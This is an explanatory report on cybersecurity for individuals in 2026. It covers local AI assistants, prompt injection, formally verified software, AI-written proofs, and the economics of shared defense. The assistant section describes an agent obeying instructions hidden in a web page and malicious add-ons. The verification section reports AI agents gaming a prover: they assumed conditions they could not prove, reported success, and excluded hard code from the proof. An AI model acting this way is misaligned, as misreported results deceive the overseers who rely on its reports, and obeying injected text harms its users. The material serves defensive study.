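
### Can a personal AI help?

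An AI assistant could, in principle, read every message before its owner does and flag scams, but it could also become the easiest way for attackers to get into the owner's accounts.

Vitalik Buterin tried to get the benefits of an AI assistant without the danger in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). The model, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, runs on Buterin's laptop, so no company sees the data. It does most of its work in a sandbox that can access only one folder and whatever else Buterin allows. A separate program lets the model read email and Signal messages and send notes to Buterin, who must manually approve any message to another person. For cryptocurrency, Buterin suggests letting the assistant spend up to about $100 a day without approval.

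Buterin argues that people and models make different mistakes, so requiring both to approve a risky action is safer than relying on either. If each missed 10% of scams, only 1% would get past both if their mistakes were independent, but as many as 10% could if they tended to miss the same ones. Nobody knows how much the mistakes overlap, and an attacker can design a message to fool both. Buterin's evidence is one example, in which the model refused to send a scam email the first time and advised against sending it the second time.

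The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page, email or document. A language model receives its owner's request and the outside text together and can't reliably tell which to obey. *IronCurtain*, a design for a more secure assistant, calls this "an unsolved problem." Buterin describes a demonstration in which researchers asked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to summarize some web pages. One page contained instructions to download and run a program, and OpenClaw followed them.

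Attackers can also get in through add-ons. Security researchers whom Buterin quotes found malicious instructions in about 15% of the OpenClaw add-ons they had seen. At that rate, someone who installed five at random would have about a 56% chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of getting at least one malicious add-on. Choosing well-known add-ons should lower the risk, though it's unclear by how much.

Running the model at home protects privacy but doesn't stop prompt injection, since the hostile text still reaches the model. The setup also requires an expensive laptop and considerable technical skill, and Buterin sent a hard programming task to Anthropic's Claude after the local model failed at it. The post warns readers not to copy the setup and assume it is secure.

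Almost anyone with an AI agent can reduce the risk of data theft by limiting what the agent can do. The blog post *Entries for March 7, 2026* explains that an agent is unsafe if it combines access to private data, exposure to outside content and the ability to send data out. Removing any one of the three makes theft much harder. For example, an agent that researches holidays doesn't need access to email, and one that sorts email doesn't need permission to send it. The post recommends giving the agent its own accounts, with access only to data that would do little harm if leaked. Manual approval also helps, but people may start clicking "yes" out of habit. The NCSC and its partners abroad also warn that agents can act faster than people can review their actions, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

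For now, it is better to use a personal AI only for advice than to give it access to everything and let it act on threats itself. A scam detector that only displays warnings can be wrong without losing anyone's money, as long as its owner doesn't take the lack of a warning as proof that a message is safe.

### What remains out of reach

People can't upgrade the encryption their bank or hospital uses. On December 2, 2026, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged organizations to replace older encryption quickly because of discoveries made with AI. *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that Prince singled out RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web traffic. The agencies have not revealed what was discovered, but say it poses no "immediate and widespread threat."

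Passkeys usually rely on the same two methods. If an attacker could work out a private key from a public one, a leaked list of public keys would be enough to log in as the people on it. Browser makers and online services have to make the change, and users will mostly receive it through updates. Users themselves can reduce the amount of old data at risk. Dehghantanha advises deleting scans of passports and tax returns from email, because attackers may be collecting encrypted data now to read later.

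Personal security measures can't prevent a breach at an organization that holds someone's data. On one day in late October, several Japanese institutions, including Sony Life Insurance and Kyushu University's hospital, reported possible leaks. A patient's passkey and updated phone would not have protected records held by the hospital. A leaked medical history can't be replaced like a password, but people can limit some of the other damage from a breach. Using a different password for each account stops criminals from using one leaked password to get into the others, and a credit freeze makes it harder for them to borrow in the victim's name.

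Often the victim has never heard of the company that attackers broke into. In November, 52 of 237 data breaches in a Japanese survey came through outside service providers, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). An attack on one provider, Plaid, affected about 2,200 companies. In the United States, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state used ARTEX in an attack through the software supplier ConnectWise. In several cases, the attackers gained high-level access to an organization's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. Customers of those organizations could not have known in time to respond.

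Attacks on essential services would do the most harm. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC says it expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Keeping some cash, a paper list of prescriptions, and stored food and water won't prevent an attack or shorten an outage, but it can prepare a household for a few days without essential services.

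## Can formally verified software remove the flaws that attackers use?

Formal verification can rule out some software flaws before anyone uses the program, while updates remove flaws after someone has found them. It requires a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets a precise written specification. So far, researchers who attack verified software have mostly found bugs around the verified part and rarely in it. But verified code is a tiny share of what runs on a phone or laptop, and a proof rules out only the flaws that its specification covers.

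### A proof about a very short program

Suppose a program holds a list of n bytes and has to return the four bytes that start at position i, counting from zero. The value of i comes from a stranger's message. If the program reads past the end of the list, it may send the stranger whatever lies next in memory, such as a password. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 exposed data from web servers in much this way. A programmer might write:

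```
if i + 4 <= n:
    return bytes i to i + 3
else:
    return an error
```

The check looks right but fails for some values of i if the computer stores i and n as 32-bit numbers. The largest such number is 4,294,967,295, and adding one to it gives zero, as when a car's odometer rolls over. If i is 4,294,967,292, then i + 4 is 0, so the check passes and the program reads far outside the list. At most four of the 4.3 billion possible values of i cause this error, so a test with a random i has about a one-in-a-billion chance of revealing it.

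Verifying the program takes four steps:

1. **Specification.** Somebody writes down what the program must do for every i and n. If all four bytes are in the list, it must return them. Otherwise it must return an error and read nothing.
2. **Assumptions.** The proof takes some things for granted. Here, n really is the length of the list, and the processor and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work as documented.
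3. **Proof.** A person or an AI tries to show that every read stays between positions 0 and n − 1. The attempt fails for the code above, because i + 4 can wrap around. Changing the check to "n ≥ 4 and i ≤ n − 4" fixes this. Since n is at least 4, n − 4 can't wrap, and i ≤ n − 4 means that the last position read, i + 3, is at most n − 1.
4. **Checker.** A small program compares each step of the proof with fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

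Testing every pair of i and n would take about 585 years at a billion pairs a second, while the proof covers them all in a few lines. But the specification has to be complete. A program that always returned an error would satisfy a specification that required only safe reads, because it would never read outside the list.

### Why finding 99% of flaws may not be enough

An attacker often needs only one flaw. If a program has 100 flaws and its developers find each with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that none remains is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, they would have to find each flaw with 99.99% probability.

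A proof can instead rule out a whole class of flaws. Some programming languages do part of this automatically. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects most code that could misuse memory. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, estimates that Rust would have caught about 80% of the vulnerabilities recorded in the Linux kernel over 25 years, according to Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026). If 80 of the 100 flaws could never occur and developers had a 99% chance of finding each of the other 20, they would have about an 82% chance of finding them all.

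Writing software in Rust takes far less work than fully proving it correct, but programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks. Rust's own standard library relies heavily on code that does this, according to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, a report by Cook, Delmas and colleagues on a large campaign to verify that code. Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors, such as giving the wrong person access to a file.

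### Verified software before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 an Australian team proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took 22 person-years, according to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), which is more than half a working day per line of C. Later proofs covered confidentiality and integrity, meaning that one program can't read or change another's data without permission.

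The verified compiler CompCert took six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof, which is about eight times the length of the compiler's own code. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported testing CompCert and many other compilers by compiling randomly generated programs and comparing the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers. The few in CompCert were in parts without proofs, and six processor-years of testing turned up no case in which its verified stages produced wrong code.

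DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried verified software on vehicles in its HACMS program between 2012 and 2017. At the start, hired attackers easily took over an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt the software of the quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, around verified components. The attackers had six weeks with the helicopter's software and control of one part of its computer, but couldn't break out of that part. Much of the helicopter's software was still unverified, and the verified parts protected the helicopter by keeping that software contained.

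Ordinary people first got verified software through their browsers. In 2017 Firefox added a verified version of a widely used encryption routine, and Chrome soon adopted verified arithmetic for most of its secure connections. Users received both in regular updates.

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent with each other. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the proven protocols. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong answers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proven part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

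### What a proof leaves out

Recent projects have similar gaps. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes AI agents that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, almost all of it from scratch, while an automatic prover checked 49,280 conditions, all of which passed. Yet in the program for SSH, a remote-login protocol, an agent had swapped two fields in the formula for making encryption keys. Nobody had specified their order, so no proof covered it. Philipp discovered the mistake when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent program. A specification error that weakened security without causing a failure would be much harder to notice.

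Bugs in unverified components can be just as serious. In early 2026 AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the common compression library zlib. Its main theorem guarantees that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which an AI agent fed lean-zip 105 million malformed or random inputs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere:

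- The part that opens archive files had no proofs. A 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes of data made it run out of memory and crash.
- Lean, the language that the program and its proofs are written in, relies on supporting code in C++. One function there added 24 to a requested size without checking for wraparound, the same mistake as in the short program above. It affected every version of Lean released until then.

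Bugs in the proof tools can also make a false statement look proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean's core checker was sound, but the trick used an option that also relies on Lean's compiler. Lean lists this extra assumption on request. Its developers fixed the memory-safety problem in about three hours and the rest in five days. Proofs used for security should avoid such options and pass several independently written checkers.

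Proofs usually assume that the hardware works correctly, too. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws, disclosed in 2018, let programs read protected memory because of how processors worked, even if the software was correct. Software can also leak secrets through side channels, such as small differences in how long it takes to use different keys. Most proofs cover only what a program computes. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that they should also cover timing, while Philipp relied on tests to check timing.

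Proving that a program is correct does not protect a user who has been deceived. For example, the encrypted messaging app Signal lets people link a second device by scanning a code. If a criminal tricks someone into scanning the wrong code, Signal will correctly encrypt that person's messages and deliver them to the criminal.

### AI starts writing the proofs

In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) reported an AI system that proved only 53.88% of the seL4 theorems it attempted. By the autumn, AI agents had written nearly all the proofs for a complete small operating system.

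*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how two MIT researchers verified xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code. Its proof has about 1.6 million lines, and tools generated about a fifth of them while AI agents wrote the rest. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions. If both researchers worked every day, it took at most about 0.6 person-years, compared with 22 for the seL4 kernel.

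That comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are specialists who designed the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were three times as long as their paper. Their proof also omits things that seL4's proofs cover, such as whether one program can learn another's data. The proof limits what the system may do but doesn't guarantee that the system will do anything. On the other hand, it extends down to individual machine instructions, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

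The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel, one in a program that runs on it and two in the model of the processor. One of the kernel bugs had escaped testing because the developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, software that imitates a processor. At startup, the emulator switched on a memory feature that the official processor specification leaves off, so the kernel would have failed on hardware that followed the specification.

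AI agents have since worked on software that people actually use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project turned these tests into specifications, and that Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error.

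In November, Google DeepMind applied AI agents to the code that Signal uses for encryption. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves several security properties of the unmodified code, including that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read older messages and that the conversation becomes secure again after such a theft.

| Software | Who wrote the proof | Lines of proof | What the proof covers |
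|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | About 200,000 in 2009 | A kernel of 8,700 lines meets its specification |
| CompCert | People | 100,000 | Compiled programs behave like their source code |
| xv6 | Mostly AI | 1.6 million | A kernel keeps its internal rules, and a few programs print only permitted output |
| 123 open-source libraries | AI | 180 million | No memory errors in the tested functions |
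| Signal's encryption code | AI | 6.5 million | Secrecy and authentication in one-to-one chats |

More lines don't mean a stronger guarantee. AI agents write long proofs, and proofs about machine instructions are longer than proofs about source code.

Both of the projects on everyday software have important limits. Claude's proofs cover the libraries as compiled for RISC-V processors, while nearly all phones use ARM and most laptops use ARM or Intel-type processors. A compiler produces different instructions for each, so the proofs don't strictly apply to the copies on most people's devices, though those copies do benefit from fixes to the source code. The Signal proof does apply to ARM instructions, but according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it covers a small program built for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.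 Proofs of this kind also depend on attackers being unable to solve certain mathematical problems, and the encryption warnings of December 2026 are a reminder that such assumptions can fail.

The cost of writing proofs has fallen a lot. Philipp estimates that human supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable work by hand, based on a single comparison in which six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's time. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that people now spend more of their effort deciding what to prove. In the Signal project, 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules being correct. A person can read all of those lines, but it takes a lot of work.

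AI agents can also cheat. One of Philipp's agents told the prover to assume the conditions it couldn't prove, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents began excluding difficult code from the proof. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed," which is true of a complete proof of a fixed statement, but these agents weakened the statement or left code out. Somebody independent therefore has to check what was proved as well as whether the proof is valid.

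### AI also finds flaws, for both sides

AI can also find flaws without proving anything about the software, which is faster than formal verification but is useful to attackers too. Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in Firefox, which was already among the most heavily tested open-source programs. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found this way.

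Attempting a proof is also an effective way to find bugs, because the proof fails where the code is wrong. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed in the open-source libraries, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents.

Attackers can use much the same methods. In the August attack through print-management software, AI agents wrote the exploits. Attackers also have less to do, because they need only one working exploit, while a developer must confirm each report, write a fix that breaks nothing else and get it onto everyone's devices. AI speeds up confirming reports and writing fixes much more than it speeds up getting those fixes onto devices.

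### Does the long run favor defenders?

Vitalik Buterin argues that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense. If good AI tools for finding bugs and verifying code are openly available, developers will run them on every version before releasing it, leaving attackers no flaws to exploit. He accepts that attackers could find many flaws in the short term if they alone had the best tools.

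Developers have an advantage over attackers because they can scan their software first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each AI scan finds each remaining flaw with 90% probability. If the developer scans it once before release, about ten flaws remain, and an attacker's first scan would find nine of them. Equal access to the tool is therefore not enough if each side uses it once. But if the developer scans five times, only 0.001 flaws remain on average. Most companies should be able to afford repeated scans, and they can delay a release until the scans find nothing.

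The calculation assumes that each scan is independent, which is too optimistic. Scans with the same model will tend to miss the same flaws, and a later model may find flaws that no current one can. Someone who attacks a router in 2030 will have newer models than the company could use to scan it before releasing it in 2026. This matters little if the company keeps scanning the software and sending updates, but if it has stopped, the attacker's advantage grows every year. A proof holds up much better over time, because no future model can find a flaw that the proof excludes unless one of the proof's assumptions is false.

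Old devices are therefore the strongest objection to Buterin's view. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI to favor the defender for new software, but thinks the outcome is more complicated for existing commercial and open-source software because of slow patching and old systems. Even if developers find nearly every flaw before attackers do, many users may remain exposed for months.

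Access to models is also unequal. Mozilla could use Mythos early, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may lack both access to the best model and time to deal with its findings. Attackers don't necessarily need the best model, as the August attack showed. Projects like Anthropic's can narrow the gap by doing the work for volunteers, but 123 libraries are a small part of the open-source code in use.

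Buterin says two kinds of bug will survive even with excellent tools. Some will arise because human intentions are hard to write down, and others will remain in less important code because companies will use AI to write more software instead of safer software. Buterin thinks neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive. That seems too confident, because attackers often get in through less important software. Few people would have called print-management software critical before August. Bugs in such programs are harmless only if a breach can't spread, and the verified components in DARPA's helicopter did stop a breach from spreading.

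Buterin's evidence for the trend is weak. It is a chart of declining bug rates based on an AI-written literature survey. A better test would be to count the serious flaws each new generation of models finds in the same well-maintained program. If the count falls from Mozilla's 271 to 50 and then to five, the supply of flaws is running out, as Buterin predicts. If each new model finds hundreds more, the supply isn't running out, at least while developers keep adding code.

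Buterin is probably right about software that is small, important and regularly updated, especially if it is formally verified. For everything people already own, attackers could keep the advantage for years, and the outcome will depend more on updates and replacement than on how good the AI tools become.

### What can an individual get today?

People can't formally verify their own phones, because a phone runs tens of millions of lines of code, much of it secret, on hardware that the owner can't inspect. But a company can verify one component and send it to every user.

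Apple has formally verified part of its encryption software, proving that its versions of two new standards designed to resist quantum computers compute what the standards require. The proof took more than 50,000 steps and revealed that an early version of the code was missing a step, which could in rare cases have silently produced wrong results. Apple says its existing tests would not have caught the error. The library containing this code runs on over 2.5 billion devices, so even if the proof had cost $10 million, that would be less than 0.4 cents per device. Apple still assumes that the compiler works correctly, and it relied on tests for some message sizes that its proof tools couldn't handle.

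Android users may get something similar. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a proof that no message from an app can crash the code that unpacks messages in Binder, the system apps use to communicate on more than three billion Android devices. The proof covers only this part of Binder, and uses a slightly remodeled version of it because the tools couldn't yet handle the original.

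A verified component is what De Moura calls "a permanent public good" only as long as its code stays the same, since any change can invalidate the proof. Until recently, this discouraged developers from verifying software that changes often. With xv6, AI agents repaired all the proofs within several hours of each change, so keeping a proof up to date may soon be routine.

Most people get verified software by using a supported phone and an up-to-date browser and leaving automatic updates on. They don't need to understand the proofs, and there is no verification setting to turn on. A small organization that writes its own software can do more. Philipp's agents produced two encryption routines and the SSH prototype with about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of AI use. However, only someone who understood the standards could have judged whether the specifications were right.

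Buyers should be wary of products advertised as "formally verified." In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technology but notes that people use the phrase to mean many different things. A useful claim states which property the developers proved, for which part and version of the product, and under what assumptions. If the maker has also published the proof, outside experts can check it, and a buyer can rely on their judgment instead of the maker's.

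## When does one person's protection depend on what others do?

A passkey protects its owner's account even if nobody else uses one, but a household that sequenced only its own sewage would learn almost nothing about an approaching epidemic. Most defenses fall in between. Other people's precautions can make a person's own more valuable or nearly unnecessary, and can also lead an attacker to target that person instead. The effect depends mainly on which routes of harm a defense blocks and whether the attacker has to choose between victims.

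### How individual efforts combine

The strength of a shared defense may depend on everyone's total effort, on the least careful person, or on the single best contribution. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) worked out how much people would contribute in each case. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with a city's defenses. The city's safety might depend on all the work its people put into one wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or on the highest of several walls.

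| Rule | Biological example | Cyber example | Whose choice sets the level if everyone acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Air purifiers that several people bring to one office | Users who make a mass scam less profitable by not falling for it | Whoever gains most relative to their cost |
| Weakest link | A home clean room, where one careless entry contaminates everyone's air | An office network, where one infected laptop can reach the others | Whoever gains least relative to their cost |
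| Best shot | The first laboratory to sequence a new pathogen, after which others can design tests | The best available fix for a flaw in shared software | Whoever gains most relative to their cost |

The sum and best-shot rules encourage free-riding, or benefiting from a defense without helping to pay for it. Suppose nine people share an office that gets one air change an hour. Each expects to lose $400 a year to infections caught there, losses fall in proportion to the concentration of pathogens, and each eACH added by purifiers costs $25 a year. Someone deciding alone would buy 3 eACH, which would cut their loss to $100. A fourth would save its buyer only $20, so nobody buys it, although it would save the office $180 in total. The combined cost of purifiers and illness would be lowest at 11 eACH, at $575 a year compared with $975 at 3 eACH.

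In a larger office, the best amount would be even higher, but the amount people bought voluntarily would stay at three. Varian proves this for any sum-type defense whose contributors are identical.

Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person. People therefore tend to match each other, and a group can settle anywhere between full care and none. Large groups are also harder to keep safe. If each person on a network has a 5% chance of opening a malicious attachment in a given year, the chance that nobody opens one is 77% in an office of five but only 8% in an office of 50.

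People cooperate somewhat more than this theory suggests. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, note that free-riding is much less common than economists traditionally predicted. In their experiments, it was rarest under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Nine colleagues might well agree to split the cost of a few more purifiers, but millions of strangers are less likely to organize sewage sequencing.

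Whose efforts matter can depend on the attacker, even when the computers are the same. An intruder who wants one particular company's files can enter through its most careless employee, so the company is only as safe as its weakest link. But *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that an attacker who targets millions of users faces the sum of their efforts, because the attack has to be profitable on average. This helps explain why most people with poor security habits are unharmed in a typical year.

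### A careless neighbor

Protection can lose value when it stops direct attacks but not harm that arrives through someone else. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modeled this problem for airlines in *Interdependent Security*. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was checked in at Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and London, and neither transfer airport inspected it.

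In the two-person version, each person faces a probability p of a direct attack that causes a loss L. Protection costs c and eliminates this risk. An unprotected neighbor passes on harm with probability q, whether or not the other person has protection. A second attack does no further damage, so nobody can lose more than L.

Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.5, L is 1,000 and c is 150. The table gives one person's expected cost.

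| | Neighbor protected | Neighbor unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Buys protection | 150 | 150 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 650 |
| Doesn't buy it | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 200 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 600 |

If the neighbor is protected, protection is worth pL = 200, so paying 150 for it makes sense. If not, it is worth only pL(1 − q) = 100, because half the time harm would come from the neighbor even if protection blocked the direct attack.

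At a price of 150, there are therefore two stable outcomes, in which neither person can gain by changing their decision alone. Either both buy protection and pay 150 each, or neither does and each loses 600 on average. To leave the worse outcome, each person only needs to be confident that the other will buy protection too.

At other prices, confidence that the other person will buy protection doesn't change what either does. Below 100, both buy it whatever the other does. Between 200 and 600, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both bought protection, but each would do even better by leaving it to the other, so neither buys it.

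The size of the effect depends heavily on q, the overall chance that harm arrives through the neighbor. Suppose instead that a successful attack on the neighbor has a 0.5 chance of spreading. Then q is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and protection is worth 180 next to an unprotected neighbor. Kunreuther and Heal use these values in their example. Two outcomes are then stable only if protection costs between 180 and 200, so a single careless neighbor rarely changes anyone's decision.

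Having many unprotected neighbors can reduce the value of protection much more than having one, at least on a computer network, where a virus can copy itself to every machine while a bomb explodes on only one plane. If the other n − 1 computers on a network are unprotected, protecting the remaining one is worth pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. When q is 0.1, that is 180 with one unprotected neighbor, 77 with nine and about 1 with 49. For an airline, the value stays near 180 however many airlines there are, because each dangerous bag is less likely to reach any particular airline when there are more of them.

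These figures assume that protection stops only attacks from outside, like a firewall around an office whose computers accept connections from each other without a login. A fully patched laptop that requires a login even from machines in the same office also blocks some attacks from inside, so its owner loses less protection when coworkers are careless.

Heal and Kunreuther later extended the model to people with different costs and risks, and gave conditions under which, if a few people start protecting themselves, all the others will too. The basic model is still used. For example, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds on it to argue that financial firms will spend too little on securing their AI agents.

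### When other people's caution replaces one's own

A respirator filters out a virus no matter who exhaled it, so it is usually more valuable when neighbors are careless. If protection in the two-person example also blocked harm from the neighbor, it would be worth 600 next to an unprotected neighbor and still 200 next to a protected one. At a price of 300, the stable outcome is that exactly one person buys protection and the other free-rides.

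That isn't necessarily a bad result. One purchase lowers their combined cost from 1,200 to 500, and a second would raise it to 600. But at a price of 700, neither would buy protection, even though one purchase would lower their combined cost to 900.

*Rational Epidemics and Their Public Control* (Geoffard and Philipson, 1996) builds this behavior into a model of a spreading disease. *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999) explains that people take more precautions as infections rise, which slows the epidemic, and stop as infections fall, which gives the disease a chance to return. It also explains that when a program protects part of the population, everyone else has less reason to protect themselves.

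Philipson concludes that private markets can't eradicate a disease as long as people have to pay for the vaccine, because demand disappears before the disease does. Of about 40 vaccines on the market in 1999, only the smallpox vaccine had eradicated its target. Free-riding can't fully explain why the others had not, since influenza, for example, mutates and infects animals, and many people with good reason to want a vaccine couldn't get one.

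How much people free-ride should depend on how bad the disease is. Suppose a respirator prevents 90% of infections, and a person would pay $10 to avoid wearing it for a day and $5,000 to avoid an infection. If the daily risk without a respirator is 1%, wearing one is worth $45 a day. If other people's precautions cut that risk to 0.1%, wearing one is worth only $4.50, so the person would stop. If the disease were so lethal that the person valued avoiding it at $10 million, the respirator would be worth wearing until the daily risk fell to about one in 900,000. The models of ordinary epidemics therefore probably overstate how quickly people would drop their precautions in a catastrophic one, provided they knew how dangerous it was.

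At very heavy exposure, other people's masks can even make a person's own mask more valuable. In the room model from earlier, someone who would inhale 10,000 infectious doses if nobody wore a mask would still inhale 50 through a respirator with a protection factor of 200, and would almost certainly be infected. If everyone else wore one too, the person's own respirator would cut the dose from 50 to 0.25 and the chance of infection from nearly 100% to 22%. The effect reverses when the dose without any masks is 0.2. A respirator then cuts the risk by 18 percentage points if nobody else wears one, but by only 0.1 points if everyone else does.

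### Protection that sends criminals elsewhere

Burglars, unlike viruses, choose their victims, so one person's protection can shift risk to others. Kunreuther and Heal imagine a burglar who picks one house at random from a street. With ten identical houses, each has a 10% chance of a break-in. If one owner installs an alarm and puts up a sign announcing it, the burglar picks from the other nine, and the risk to each rises to 11.1%. The owner's risk falls by ten percentage points, and the neighbors' risks rise by ten points in total. Because the alarm only moves the crime, people will spend too much on alarms if everyone considers only their own risk.

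Hidden protection has the opposite effect. Lojack is a small radio transmitter concealed in a car, which police can switch on after a theft. American thieves could not tell which cars had one. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied how car theft changed as Lojack spread. According to NBER's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three devices installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars, and used the signals to find the workshops where thieves dismantled cars for parts.

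Car owners who installed Lojack received less than 10% of its total benefit, because the device made their own cars no less likely to be stolen than anyone else's. People will buy far too few of a product that mostly helps strangers. Car theft in Boston fell by 50% after Lojack arrived, but this is weaker evidence than the estimate per device because many other things could have changed in those years.

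In Mexico, thieves could in effect tell which cars had the same device, because Ford installed it in every new car of certain models in four states and advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the theft risk of these cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year, so roughly a fifth of the reduction was displaced. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, probably because many thieves wanted parts for a particular car.

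Visible protection therefore moved some thefts but prevented many more. The street of ten houses is an extreme case because the burglar always breaks in somewhere. Real criminals may give up if the remaining targets are too far away or not worth the trouble.

### When do cyberattacks move to someone else?

One person's defenses can displace an attack onto someone else only if the attacker has to choose between targets, and many online attackers don't. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, separates attacks by how their cost grows. A scalable attack, such as a phishing email sent to millions, costs little more when the number of targets doubles, so the attacker tries everyone. One person's passkey doesn't put others at greater risk, because they would have received the email anyway. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each victim, so the attacker may pass over a target that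 looks difficult for an easier one.

Even a scalable attack can have a bottleneck at a later stage. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the money and forward it irreversibly. Each mule is useful only once or twice. If a gang has 1,000 stolen passwords but only enough mules to empty 50 accounts, and one customer switches to a passkey, the gang can empty somebody else's account instead. The number of victims starts to fall only when fewer than 50 of the accounts remain vulnerable. Cryptocurrency has since given criminals other ways to collect money, so this bottleneck may matter less than it did in 2016.

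An attack that Amazon Web Services (AWS) investigated in early 2026 shows how hard it is to recognize displacement. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices without a second login step. When a network was well defended, the attacker "simply moved on to softer targets."

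But the attacker was scanning the internet for exposed firewalls and would probably have found the less protected targets anyway. A well-defended company made things worse for others only if the attacker used the time saved to break further into their networks. That is plausible, because the later stages of an attack seem to have taken more manual work, but AWS's account doesn't show how often it happened.

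AI is making some attacks scalable that weren't before. In the past, criminals could either put a lot of work into one valuable victim or send the same crude attack to millions. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that criminals no longer have to choose, because language models can cheaply tailor an attack to each person. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about organizations once too small to be worth an attacker's time.

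An example shows how this changes the value of other people's protection. Suppose a tailored scam takes $1,000 from one unprotected person in 200, an average of $5 per attempt. If each attempt requires $50 of human work, criminals will target only people who look unusually rich or gullible. If AI lowers the cost to $1, targeting everyone becomes profitable.

Ordinary people then become worth a scammer's effort. But if the scammer can't tell who is protected, every attempt on a protected person wastes a dollar. Once more than 80% of people have protection, the average return per attempt falls below $1 and the scam stops paying, which also spares people without protection. This Lojack effect gets harder to achieve as AI gets cheaper, because at ten cents an attempt, more than 98% of people would need protection.

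The benefit to others disappears if attackers can easily check who is protected, since they can then skip those people. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit, the attacker has to find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among good targets as among other people. If the number of good targets halves and attackers can't see which ones are gone, the trait has to be 1,000 times as common. Herley suggests that banks could also create fake accounts to waste attackers' effort. AI may make attackers better at telling real targets from fake ones, but nobody appears to have measured whether it has.

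### Is defense a public good?

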